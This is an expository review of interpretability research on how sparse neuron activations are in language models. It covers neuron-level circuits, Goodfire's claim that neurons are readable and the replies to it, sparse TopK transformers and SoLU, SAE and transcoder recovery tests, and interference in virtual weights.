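Most current language models have almost no exact zeros to count. In place of ReLU they use smooth functions such as SiLU, which multiplies a number by a value between 0 and 1 that grows with the number. SiLU(3) is about 2.86 and SiLU(−3) about −0.14, so a negative input usually gives a small result instead of zero. Most of these models also have gated layers, where each neuron computes two weighted sums of the input x:

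h = (W_u x) ⊙ SiLU(W_g x)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so the second sum acts as a gate on the first. If a neuron's first sum is 2 and its gate sum is 3, the activation is about 5.7. If the gate sum is −3, the activation is about −0.28. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that either sum can be positive or negative, and the four combinations sometimes have quite different functions. A strong positive activation can come from two positive sums or two negative ones.

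In such models, researchers define sparsity by how many activations they can remove before the model gets noticeably worse. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, kept the largest activations in each layer until their absolute values reached a chosen fraction p of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. For example, p = 0.99 keeps only the first entry of (4, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01). They defined a model's critical sparsity as the highest share of zeros at which it kept at least 99% of its average accuracy on nine tasks.

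Critical sparsity measures how much removal of activations a model tolerates, so the figure depends on how large a drop in performance the researcher accepts. Each removal here changes the output slightly, whereas removing an exact zero from a ReLU layer changes nothing. A removed activation may also have carried information that the nine tasks did not need. The percentages are therefore not comparable with those for T5.

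In Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google, critical sparsity rose from 50% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 74% in the 27-billion-parameter model. The trend was less regular in other families, such as Qwen2.5, where critical sparsity was 71% at 3 billion parameters, 61% at 7 billion and 66% at 32 billion. As in T5, the larger Gemma model needed a smaller share of its neurons but more neurons in total. The smaller model has 26 layers of 6,912 neurons and the larger has 62 layers of 21,504, so the number of neurons kept on each token rises from roughly 89,000 to 345,000.

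### Circuits made of neurons

Those counts cover all the neurons a model needs for a range of tasks, but explaining one behaviour may take far fewer. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to a singular or plural subject, such as "is" after "The parent" and "are" after "The parents". They used four sentence templates, some with a distracting noun between subject and verb. For each template, they selected neurons using 300 pairs of sentences and tested the selection on 40 others.

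The test compares how strongly the model prefers the correct verb with and without most of its neurons. Arora and colleagues kept the k neurons that seemed to matter most and fixed each of the others at its average activation over the sentences. If m is the model's preference for the correct verb, then

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

For example, if the preference is 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron fixed at its average and 4.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. Completeness is the same score with the circuit fixed at its averages and everything else left intact. It should be close to zero, since a high score would mean that neurons outside the circuit could produce the preference without it.

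About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which made the neuron circuits as small and faithful as those built from SAE latents. Two changes from earlier comparisons produced this result. One was to use the neurons' activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier work had usually used the MLP layer's output, where the contributions of all the layer's neurons are already mixed into the channels of the residual stream. Arora and colleagues suggest that activations give smaller circuits because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes neurons special directions in their space, whereas nothing comparable singles out the output channels.

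Arora and colleagues also changed how they estimated each neuron's importance. The common method, integrated gradients, averages the effect of small changes at several points between two inputs, and its estimates are noisy in deep models. With this method, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE latents did. They closed the gap with RelP, which holds parts of the nonlinear operations fixed at their values for the current input, so that one backward pass gives every neuron's contribution. They used this simplified model only to choose neurons and ran the final tests on the original model.

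A circuit of 200 neurons is about 0.04% of the roughly 459,000 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. However, fixing the other neurons at their average activations preserves whatever the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons account for the choice between "is" and "are", but the model's prediction that a verb comes next may depend on many others.

In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying the name of a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states, and manipulating any group except the one for the concept "state" changed its first choice of answer. Adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state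 instead of the capital on most of 50 similar questions. Because the 23 neurons were chosen for their clear descriptions, they are weak evidence of how readable the other 234 are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Goodfire's case for reading neurons directly

In October 2026, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had been wrong to blame superposition for polysemantic neurons. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and attributes the confusing neurons of early image models mainly to flaws in their architecture and to weak research tools. He reports that fixing the architectural flaws in one well-known image model made at least 99% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, where almost none had been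 before.

Cammarata reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model from Alibaba. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron's range as separate "poles" and estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI estimated that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, by its most generous measure.

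Those estimates differ because the standards changed, as well as the models and tools. Cammarata counts related responses as one job when he can see how one grew out of another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". A stricter judge could call that two features. Cammarata also notes that the answer depends on how weak a response one includes. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

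The following month, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) gave the argument a more measurable form in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, using the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On every token, they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the experts chosen for that token, leaving 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%, so the strongest activations carried most of the information needed for prediction. Most of a neuron's influence came from roughly the top and bottom 3% of its range.

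Tigges and colleagues then classified what each neuron does by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. They call each distinct pattern a mode. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron was mainly for Colorado but also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Examining a neuron's connections as well as the texts that activate it can reveal a common purpose behind responses that seem unrelated.

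To test whether they had understood the neurons, the researchers had AI agents write a short description of each one and gave the descriptions to another model. That model could then tell passages that made a neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because a vague description such as "American places" would often be enough to separate a passage about Colorado from random text.

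In a more demanding test, the model had to predict the neuron's activation on each token of passages where the neuron fired strongly. Removing a neuron harms the language model's predictions, and putting the simulated activations in its place undid 73% of the harm that could be undone. In another test, text that the model wrote from the descriptions made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture what drives the strongest activations, but weaker evidence that they explain the weak ones, most of which Tigges and colleagues had set aside as unimportant.

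### Support and doubts

Work from Anthropic's fellowship programme supports part of Goodfire's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they add to a model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to questions about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", which appears in the names of both the tool (John the Ripper) and the Gospel. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

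In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron could still have unrelated functions on different occasions. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of these represent related concepts. On this account, knowledge can be readable in individual neurons without any one neuron containing a whole fact.

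Learned features still score higher than neurons on the usual tests of interpretability, and transcoders score higher than SAEs, according to results cited in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026). A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce what an MLP layer computes, using only a few active units at a time. But the paper also reports that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", so the two approaches may often find the same units.

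Another doubt is whether neurons that look readable on some text would look readable on other text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a response to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the results came from. One reason to interpret a model is to anticipate what it will do in unfamiliar situations, so testingthewaters suggested trying the methods on nonsense, on patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and on prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. An explanation that works on ordinary text may add little to what a person could predict by reading the prompt.

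### The share of neurons and the number of neurons

Goodfire's figure of 92.2% comes from one model. On 28 November 2026, a group posting as inneratom-ai published *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, which reports measurements of 23 open-weight models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token uses the whole network, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The group allowed each model the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token.

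In all four families of dense models, the share of neurons that were necessary fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number of necessary neurons rose about twentyfold. The table gives the results for each family.

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
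|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons that are active shows how selective a model is and how much of its computation an engineer might skip. The number of active neurons matters more to a person trying to explain a prediction, because that person has to examine each one. At one minute per neuron, examining 14,000 neurons would take about six working weeks, and examining 286,000 would take well over two working years. The largest Gemma 3 model averages about 4,600 active neurons per layer.

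Part of the increase may come from setting the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% of the original loss, which is usually lower in larger models. If a smaller model has a loss of 3 and a larger one a loss of 2, their losses can rise by 0.087 and 0.058 respectively. The larger model therefore has to stay closer to its original predictions in absolute terms, which probably requires more neurons. This would not affect the accuracy-based measurements of Szatkowski and colleagues, in which the number of neurons kept also rose about fourfold between the Gemma models with 1 and 27 billion parameters.

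inneratom-ai also qualifies the original result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Besides the experts chosen for each token, that model has a shared expert that always runs, and Goodfire left all its neurons untouched. Including them, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. When the group ranked all the active neurons together, it needed 12% to stay within the same rise in loss. The model is still quite sparse by this standard, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

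The router assigns tokens to experts, and this sorting may also make neurons look more specialised. An expert that receives mostly dates will contain neurons whose strongest activations are mostly on dates, regardless of how those neurons would respond to other words. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token, or tested Cammarata's estimate that 90% of poles have one main job.

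The length of the list also depends on what is being explained. The reply's figure is the number of neurons needed to preserve the whole prediction, whereas Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 to explain one grammatical choice. A model can need hundreds of thousands of neurons per token and still have a small circuit for a particular behaviour. Automated descriptions also help with the longer lists, though someone still has to combine them into an explanation.

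### Dense connections between the active neurons

All of these models have dense weights. In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the residual stream has 5,376 channels. Each neuron reads every channel twice, once for each of its two sums, and writes to every channel, so it has 16,128 weights. A neuron that is silent on a token has no effect there, but each active neuron still depends on every channel.

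Arora and colleagues tried to reduce the number of connections as well as neurons. For the verb task, they started with the 1,000 most important neurons, which had up to 500,000 possible connections per example. Their best method needed about 100,000 of these to exceed 80% faithfulness, or roughly 100 per starting neuron. The 200-neuron circuit had worked when it kept all the connections among its neurons.

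## A language model trained to use eight neurons at a time

A designer can also build activation sparsity into a language model from the start by adding an operation to each MLP layer that lets only a few neurons pass on their output. The model then learns to predict text under that limit. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model in which at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer are active on any token. Korznikov had also led the comparison of SAEs with random baselines. The new model was partly meant to make such tests easier, because researchers know exactly which units each of its layers adds together.

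Each MLP layer computes

MLP(x) = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

Here x is the layer's input, a list of 256 numbers from the residual stream. Each row of V_in holds one neuron's 256 incoming weights, and the corresponding column of V_out holds its 256 outgoing weights. Both matrices are dense. With K = 8, the output is a weighted sum of at most eight columns of V_out. TopK SAEs use the same operation to approximate a model's activations, whereas here the sparse sum is the model's own computation.

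K-winners is much older than language models. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) traces it to a 1989 network by Majani and colleagues that picked out the K largest of N numbers. The 2019 paper used k-winners to protect networks against inputs designed to fool them, and *How Can We Be So Dense?* used it to make networks less sensitive to noise, but neither aimed to make neurons readable.

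### The price in width

Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Every model had five layers and a residual stream of 256 channels. The number of neurons per layer ranged from 256 to 16,384, doubling at each step, and K was 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. A simple formula fitted the models' losses fairly well:

loss ≈ 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

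M is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the predicted loss by about 3% (a factor of 8^0.015). By this estimate, a model that activates one-eighth as many neurons needs layers 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss.

Limiting a model to K = 8 raises its loss more relative to a dense model than relative to a model with K = 64, because K = 64 is already a tight limit. The main model, with 8,192 neurons per layer and K = 8, has about the same loss as a model with no limit and one-eighth as many neurons per layer (1,024). The formula is too rough to predict small differences in loss. It predicts a loss of 1.44 for the main model, whose actual loss is 1.466. This error of nearly 2% is more than half the size of the effect of cutting K from 64 to 8.

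Very wide layers with a small K also leave neurons unused. Every 1,000 training steps, Korznikov and colleagues reset the weights of neurons that had almost never fired. Even so, 22.9% of neurons were dead in the model with 16,384 neurons per layer and K = 8. They chose the model with 8,192 neurons per layer for their experiments because it was the sparsest one with few dead neurons (3.5%).

### Scores for single neurons

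To measure how readable the neurons were, Korznikov and colleagues sampled 100 from each model. They gave a language model, GPT-4o-mini, the passages that activated each neuron most strongly and asked it to describe the neuron. Using only that description, GPT-4o-mini then had to sort 20 new passages into ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The score is the average share it sorted correctly, and guessing would give 0.5.

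| Model | Neurons per layer | Limit on active neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow dense model | 256 | none | 0.565 |
| Dense model with the same loss | 1,024 | none | 0.605 |
| Dense model with the same width | 8,192 | none | 0.667 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 8 | 0.866 |

A description was enough to sort about 17 of 20 passages correctly for the Sparse Transformer and 12 of 20 for the dense model with the same loss. The dense model with the same width best isolates the effect of sparsity, because it differs only in lacking TopK. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.61 to 0.72, well below the Sparse Transformer's 0.82 to 0.91, so most of the improvement came from TopK rather than the extra neurons.

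A neuron can score highly even if it represents something simple. Heap and colleagues found similar scores for SAEs trained on real and randomised transformers, but latents from the randomised models tended to respond to only one or a few distinct tokens, which made them easy to describe. Korznikov and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen neurons of the Sparse Transformer by hand and found a recognisable concept for each. Some concepts were close to single words, such as "who" or "Today". Others depended on more context, such as the moral at the end of a story or "from" in phrases like "tired from playing".

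The test also gives little weight to weak activations, because it samples active passages in proportion to how strongly the neuron fires. In ordinary language models, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found that neurons' strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features, but that neurons did noticeably worse when the sample covered their whole range of activations. TopK removes many weak activations, but not all. One neuron in the Sparse Transformer's fourth layer fires most strongly on the colon or dash before a surprise, as in "something they had never seen before:". It also fires about a tenth as strongly on the first word of "It was foolish to throw the telephone away".

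### Softmax Linear Units and hidden features

Weak activations had already caused trouble for an earlier design. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make neurons more readable by replacing the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x ⊙ softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, with much larger fractions for the larger numbers. Strong neurons therefore suppress weak ones. For example, (4,1,4,1) becomes roughly (2,0,2,0). A feature with its own neuron keeps most of its strength, since (4,0,0,0) barely changes, but one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks from (1,1,1,1) to (¼,¼,¼,¼). Elhage and colleagues hoped this would encourage the model to give features their own neurons.

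"Softmax Linear Units" compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters). The evaluators, who were some of the paper's authors, spent a minute or two on each neuron without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons tested from each model, that is about five more neurons, which could easily be chance.

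On its own, SoLU made models perform as if they were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding layer normalisation after it, which shifts a list of numbers to an average of zero and rescales it to a fixed spread. But the rescaling also restores what SoLU has suppressed. SoLU turns (4,4,0,0) into about (1.96,1.96,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) into about (0.37,0.37,0,0), but normalisation turns both into (1,1,−1,−1). A feature spread over several neurons can therefore look negligible in the activations before normalisation and still have its full effect on the rest of the model.

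Elhage and colleagues found signs that the models used this loophole. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. One researcher sorted about a thousand of its activations by hand and found that weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalisation than before. The check was informal and not blinded, but it fits the recovery in performance, and the researchers concluded that SoLU probably made some features easier to read while hiding others. They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations.

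TopK closes this loophole because it sets the activations of all but eight neurons to exactly zero, and rescaling cannot bring them back. Those neurons therefore add nothing to the Sparse Transformer's residual stream. However, a feature could still be spread over several of the eight active neurons, and a neuron could still respond to several features.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues argued that sparse training would not prevent polysemantic neurons in language models. They had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons. They explained this with an example of four features that are equally common, never occur together, and are each followed by a different token. A single neuron can only fire or stay silent. If it fires for only the first feature, the model predicts that case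 perfectly but guesses among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two of the features, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the polysemantic neuron gives better predictions.

The incentive disappears if there are enough neurons. With four neurons, one for each feature, the loss in this example would be zero. The Sparse Transformer has an unusually large number of neurons for the simple text it was trained on, which may be why Bricken and colleagues' result does not apply to it more strongly. On richer text, a layer of the same width would have a larger number of useful features to represent, so the incentive to combine them would be stronger.

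### Circuits of about a dozen neurons

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for the neurons behind individual predictions. The Sparse Transformer gives "eat" a 98% probability of being the next word after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". The researchers ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and searched for a small group that could produce it. They tested faithfulness and completeness much as Arora and colleagues did, but set the removed neurons to zero instead of to their averages and expressed both scores as a share of the original probability. A lower completeness score is again better.

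Eleven neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2. If each of the ten words is one token, at most 400 neurons fire across the prompt, and the circuit contains about 3% of that number. Some neurons in the first layer respond to words such as "something" and "to", and others in the first two layers represent a hungry character. Later neurons promote verbs and finally "eat". When the researchers set the hunger neuron to minus five times its normal activation, "eat" became much less likely, while unrelated verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" became more likely.

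They repeated the search on 15 other prompts. For 15 of the 16 prompts, a circuit of no more than 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median was 12 neurons. Some of these circuits leave out a lot of what the model does. For "She brushed her hair and looked in the", three neurons were enough to predict "mirror", but removing them left 90% of the word's original probability, so other neurons could evidently produce it too.

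Korznikov and colleagues did not report circuits for their dense models, so it is unclear how much of this compactness is due to TopK. They also used only prompts where the model gave the answer a probability of at least 80%. Their circuits cannot be fairly compared with the 200-neuron circuit that Arora and colleagues needed in Llama 3.1 8B, because that circuit had to work across many sentences, while each circuit here explains one prediction.

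### The weights behind eight active neurons

On a single token, the eight active neurons in a layer have 8 × 256 = 2,048 incoming weights between them, out of 8,192 × 256 = 2,097,152 in the layer's input matrix. Different tokens activate different neurons, so an account of how the layer behaves on all inputs has to cover the full matrix. Activation sparsity greatly reduced the number of weights involved in one prediction, but the full matrix has eight times as many weights as the input matrix of the dense model with the same loss, which has 262,144.

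Even for one token, the 2,048 weights don't fully explain which neurons fired. Under TopK, a neuron fires only if its total is positive and among the eight highest. A neuron with a total of 1.2 fires if seven others have higher totals but not if eight do, even though its own inputs and weights are the same in both cases. Explaining why these eight neurons fired therefore requires explaining why the other 8,184 had lower totals, which involves every weight in the matrix.

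A neuron is active only if its total exceeds the ninth-largest total, so a researcher who knows that threshold can explain each active neuron from its own 256 weights. But the threshold changes with every token, and the competition between neurons complicates experiments. If a researcher suppresses an active neuron before applying TopK, the neuron with the ninth-largest total takes its place, and the measured effect combines the loss of one neuron with the addition of another.

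### A test of SAEs and transcoders with known answers

Every output of a Sparse Transformer layer is a sum of known columns of V_out, so Korznikov and colleagues could check whether SAEs and transcoders recover those columns. They trained an SAE that worked from the middle layer's output and a transcoder that worked from its input. Both had 8,192 latents with eight active at a time, the same numbers as the layer. For each true column, they then found the most similar learned direction and averaged the cosine similarities.

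The transcoder scored 0.709 and the SAE 0.465. For comparison, 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions would score about 0.24. The transcoder's error in reproducing the output was about a quarter of the SAE's. The transcoder did better in every variation the researchers tried, including different values of K and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka designs, with three runs of each.

These should have been ideal conditions for an SAE. SAEs assume that activations are sums of a few entries from a fixed dictionary, which is exactly true here, and this one had the right number of latents and the right L0. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the result to the training objective. An SAE can reconstruct the output well using directions that differ from the model's own, while a transcoder must also reproduce how the layer maps inputs to outputs. The encoder may also be part of the problem. The SAE's encoder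 has to identify, in one step, which eight of 8,192 overlapping columns produced a list of only 256 numbers. The transcoder's encoder receives the same input that the layer used to select those eight.

Even the transcoder recovered the neurons only approximately, since its score corresponds to an average angle of about 45 degrees between a true column and its closest match. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* measured how many of an ordinary model's neurons a transcoder finds. In one layer of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, a transcoder with about 32,000 features had a close match for 78% of the neurons, and one with about 256,000 had a close match for 93%. Features that matched a neuron tended to reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a different random start, whereas the other features varied much more.

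### Compressing the sparse layer into a dense one

The superposition hypothesis describes a dense layer as a compressed version of a much wider, sparser one. Korznikov and colleagues built such a layer by training 1,024 neurons, with no limit on how many could be active, to imitate the Sparse Transformer's middle layer. The copy's error was about 8% of the variance in the output.

They then measured how strongly each dense neuron fired, on average, when a given sparse neuron was active. For a typical sparse neuron, about 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons accounted for 80% of this activity, so each sparse neuron was concentrated on about 2% of the dense layer. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse ones. This second figure is less informative because it largely follows from the first. If 8,192 sparse neurons are each linked to 20 of the 1,024 dense neurons, the average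 dense neuron must be linked to 160 sparse ones.

One dense neuron combined four sparse neurons with unrelated roles, including one that predicts body parts after "own" and one that predicts expressions of time after "upon". Sparse neurons that often fired together tended to share dense neurons more than those that rarely fired together. The researchers averaged the weights of the sparse neurons combined in each dense neuron, in proportion to their influence, and compared the result with the dense neuron's actual weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, against 0.15 when they shuffled the pairing. The average therefore leaves almost two-thirds of the squared length of a dense neuron's weights unexplained (1 − 0.60² = 0.64).

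In this experiment, compressing readable neurons produced polysemantic ones. Polysemantic neurons in ordinary language models may arise differently, because those models learn directly from text and have no wide, sparse layer to imitate.

### Larger models and harder text

Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that the Sparse Transformer's five layers and its training on children's stories limit what it can represent. Its neurons represent phrases, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and the researchers consider the model too small for abstract reasoning and knowledge of the world.

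Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) tried a related design on more varied text in *TopK Language Models*. They trained models with up to 24 layers on about 20 billion tokens of educational web pages. They applied TopK to the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next, instead of to the neurons inside the MLP, and kept 64 of 1,024 or 2,048 entries in every layer except the last two. Introducing the limit gradually over the first fifth of training made the models learn better. Individual entries responded to a narrower range of tokens than in dense models, and amplifying one associated with "work" steered the model towards that topic.

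The limit made predictions worse. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 11.76 to 14.96 in the 24-layer model with 1,024 entries. Doubling the width lowered the sparse model's perplexity to 11.63, about level with the narrower dense model's. But on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions where guessing scores about 25%, the wider sparse model answered only 33% correctly, compared with 56% for the narrower dense model. Korznikov and colleagues matched their sparse and dense models by loss alone, so a similar gap in ability could have gone unnoticed.

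## Sparse features joined by dense connections

Neither SAEs nor sparse MLP layers limit how many earlier features can affect a later one. In a transformer, most of these effects travel through the residual stream, and their strength depends on the model's dense weights.

### Virtual weights

Suppose an earlier feature i has activation aᵢ and adds the list of numbers aᵢdᵢ to the residual stream, where dᵢ is the feature's output direction. A later feature j multiplies the stream, entry by entry, with its own input direction eⱼ and adds up the products. Because the stream is a sum of contributions, feature i's share of that total is

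aᵢ(eⱼ · dᵢ)

The number eⱼ · dᵢ is the virtual weight from feature i to feature j. Like an ordinary weight, it is the same for every input and is multiplied by the earlier feature's activation. If the path passes through a matrix M, for example in an attention layer, the virtual weight is eⱼ · Mdᵢ. The virtual weight follows from the directions dᵢ and eⱼ, which the two features also use for their connections to thousands of others, and the model doesn't store it anywhere.

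With the sizes of the Sparse Transformer (8,192 earlier features, 8,192 later ones and a residual stream of 256 channels), there are about 67 million virtual weights, but the directions behind them contain only 4.2 million numbers. If all the directions were random and had length 1, the virtual weights would average zero and have a typical size of 1/√256 = 1/16, and almost none would be exactly zero. The table of connections would be dense even though none of them served a purpose. About 900 of the 8,192 virtual weights into any later feature would be larger than 0.1 in absolute value, and the largest would be about 0.25, so a useful connection with a strength of 0.1 would be very hard to pick out.

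A network can still work under these conditions if few features are active at once. If eight earlier features are active at strength 1, their accidental contributions to a later feature partly cancel, and their sum is typically about √8/16, or 0.18. If a later feature fires only when its total exceeds 0.7, accidental contributions will wrongly activate about one of the 8,192 later features every three tokens. If all the earlier features were active, the typical sum would be about 5.7, and about 3,700 later features would fire by accident. Sparse activation keeps the interference tolerable on each input, so training puts little pressure on the network to remove the accidental connections, and the table stays dense.

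### Interference in a toy model

Anthropic researchers call these accidental connections interference weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in the small networks from "Toy Models of Superposition", which compute a reconstruction x′ of the features x:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

In the first network, W compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and Wᵀ expands them back to 100. The virtual weights are the entries of the 100-by-100 matrix WᵀW. Ideally, each feature would affect only its own reconstruction, so the matrix would have 100 nonzero entries on the diagonal and 9,900 zeros elsewhere. This is impossible because the features pass through only 20 numbers.

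Olah and colleagues consider several definitions of interference. One defines it as the difference between a virtual weight and the weight that an uncompressed network would have. Another counts a virtual weight as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. These definitions can give different results. A weight of 0.8 that would ideally be 1 contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition but is a useful weight under the second.

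When the researchers trained the same network twice from different random starts, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder example, with 128 features compressed into 16 numbers, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding the small weights would not have separated the two kinds. Olah and colleagues call the note very preliminary and ask readers to treat it like results shared at a lab meeting.

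Interference weights affect what a model computes, and one hypothesis is that they help cause adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model fail. Whether a researcher can ignore them therefore depends on the research goal. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably ignore them, because they don't reflect anything the model gained from training, but say this claim needs serious scrutiny. Someone trying to predict failures on unusual inputs has more reason to account for them.

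### Interference in a language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson looked for the same effect in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 channels and 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features, then multiplied out every path between tokens, positions, features and output scores. This produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

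In one example, the model has to finish the word ACETYLCHOLINE with "E" after the token "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the output scores, the largest virtual weight is to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. An imperfect dictionary cannot explain this weight, because it connects two tokens directly, without involving the transcoder.

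Turner and colleagues measured each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output, whether good or bad. For a weight w that feeds the score of one token, it is

½w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

where s is the activation at the start of the connection and p is the probability that the model gives to the token at the end. If s is always 1, a weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.00001 has an effectiveness of about 0.00002. A weight of 1 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 4,000 times as much. This is how the weight from "IN" to "utions" can be so large and yet have an effectiveness about a thousand times lower than the most effective weights from "IN". Other paths make "utions" so improbable that raising its score changes very little.

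A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the researchers remove it, so a harmful weight has a negative value. Estimating helpfulness takes a lot of data, because most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others. Turner and colleagues measured a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens. On average, 47.6% of the weights helped, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% did harm. If interference includes everything irrelevant or harmful, it makes up slightly more than half of the table. That share is uncertain, because many of the averages were too close to zero for their sign to be reliable. The harmful effects in the sample added up to only about a thirteenth of the helpful ones.

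The size of a virtual weight was a poor guide to its helpfulness. The largest weights for a feature that detects Chinese text promote pieces of Chinese characters, which makes sense, but the largest weights for a feature that detects the ends of French and other European words promote Arabic script. Effectiveness was a better guide. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, though moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

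Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, from 3.38. But that still leaves about 99 million connections, or 34 for every parameter in the original model. The most helpful 2.4% of weights account for about 90% of the total help in the sample, which would mean roughly eight million connections across the whole table. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better way of ranking the weights would produce a much sparser table. They suspect the choice of features is the obstacle, since the same model can have dense connections between one set of features and sparse connections between another, as layer A did in the first section.

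### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph leaves out most of the table of virtual weights because it describes a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and the strength of each direct connection between them is the virtual weight times the earlier feature's activation. In the example with 8,192 features on each side and eight active, at most 64 of the 67 million virtual weights can appear for one token. The interference weights among those 64 are mostly small, so a researcher can discard them along with other minor contributions. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference weights was their main motivation for studying attribution graphs.

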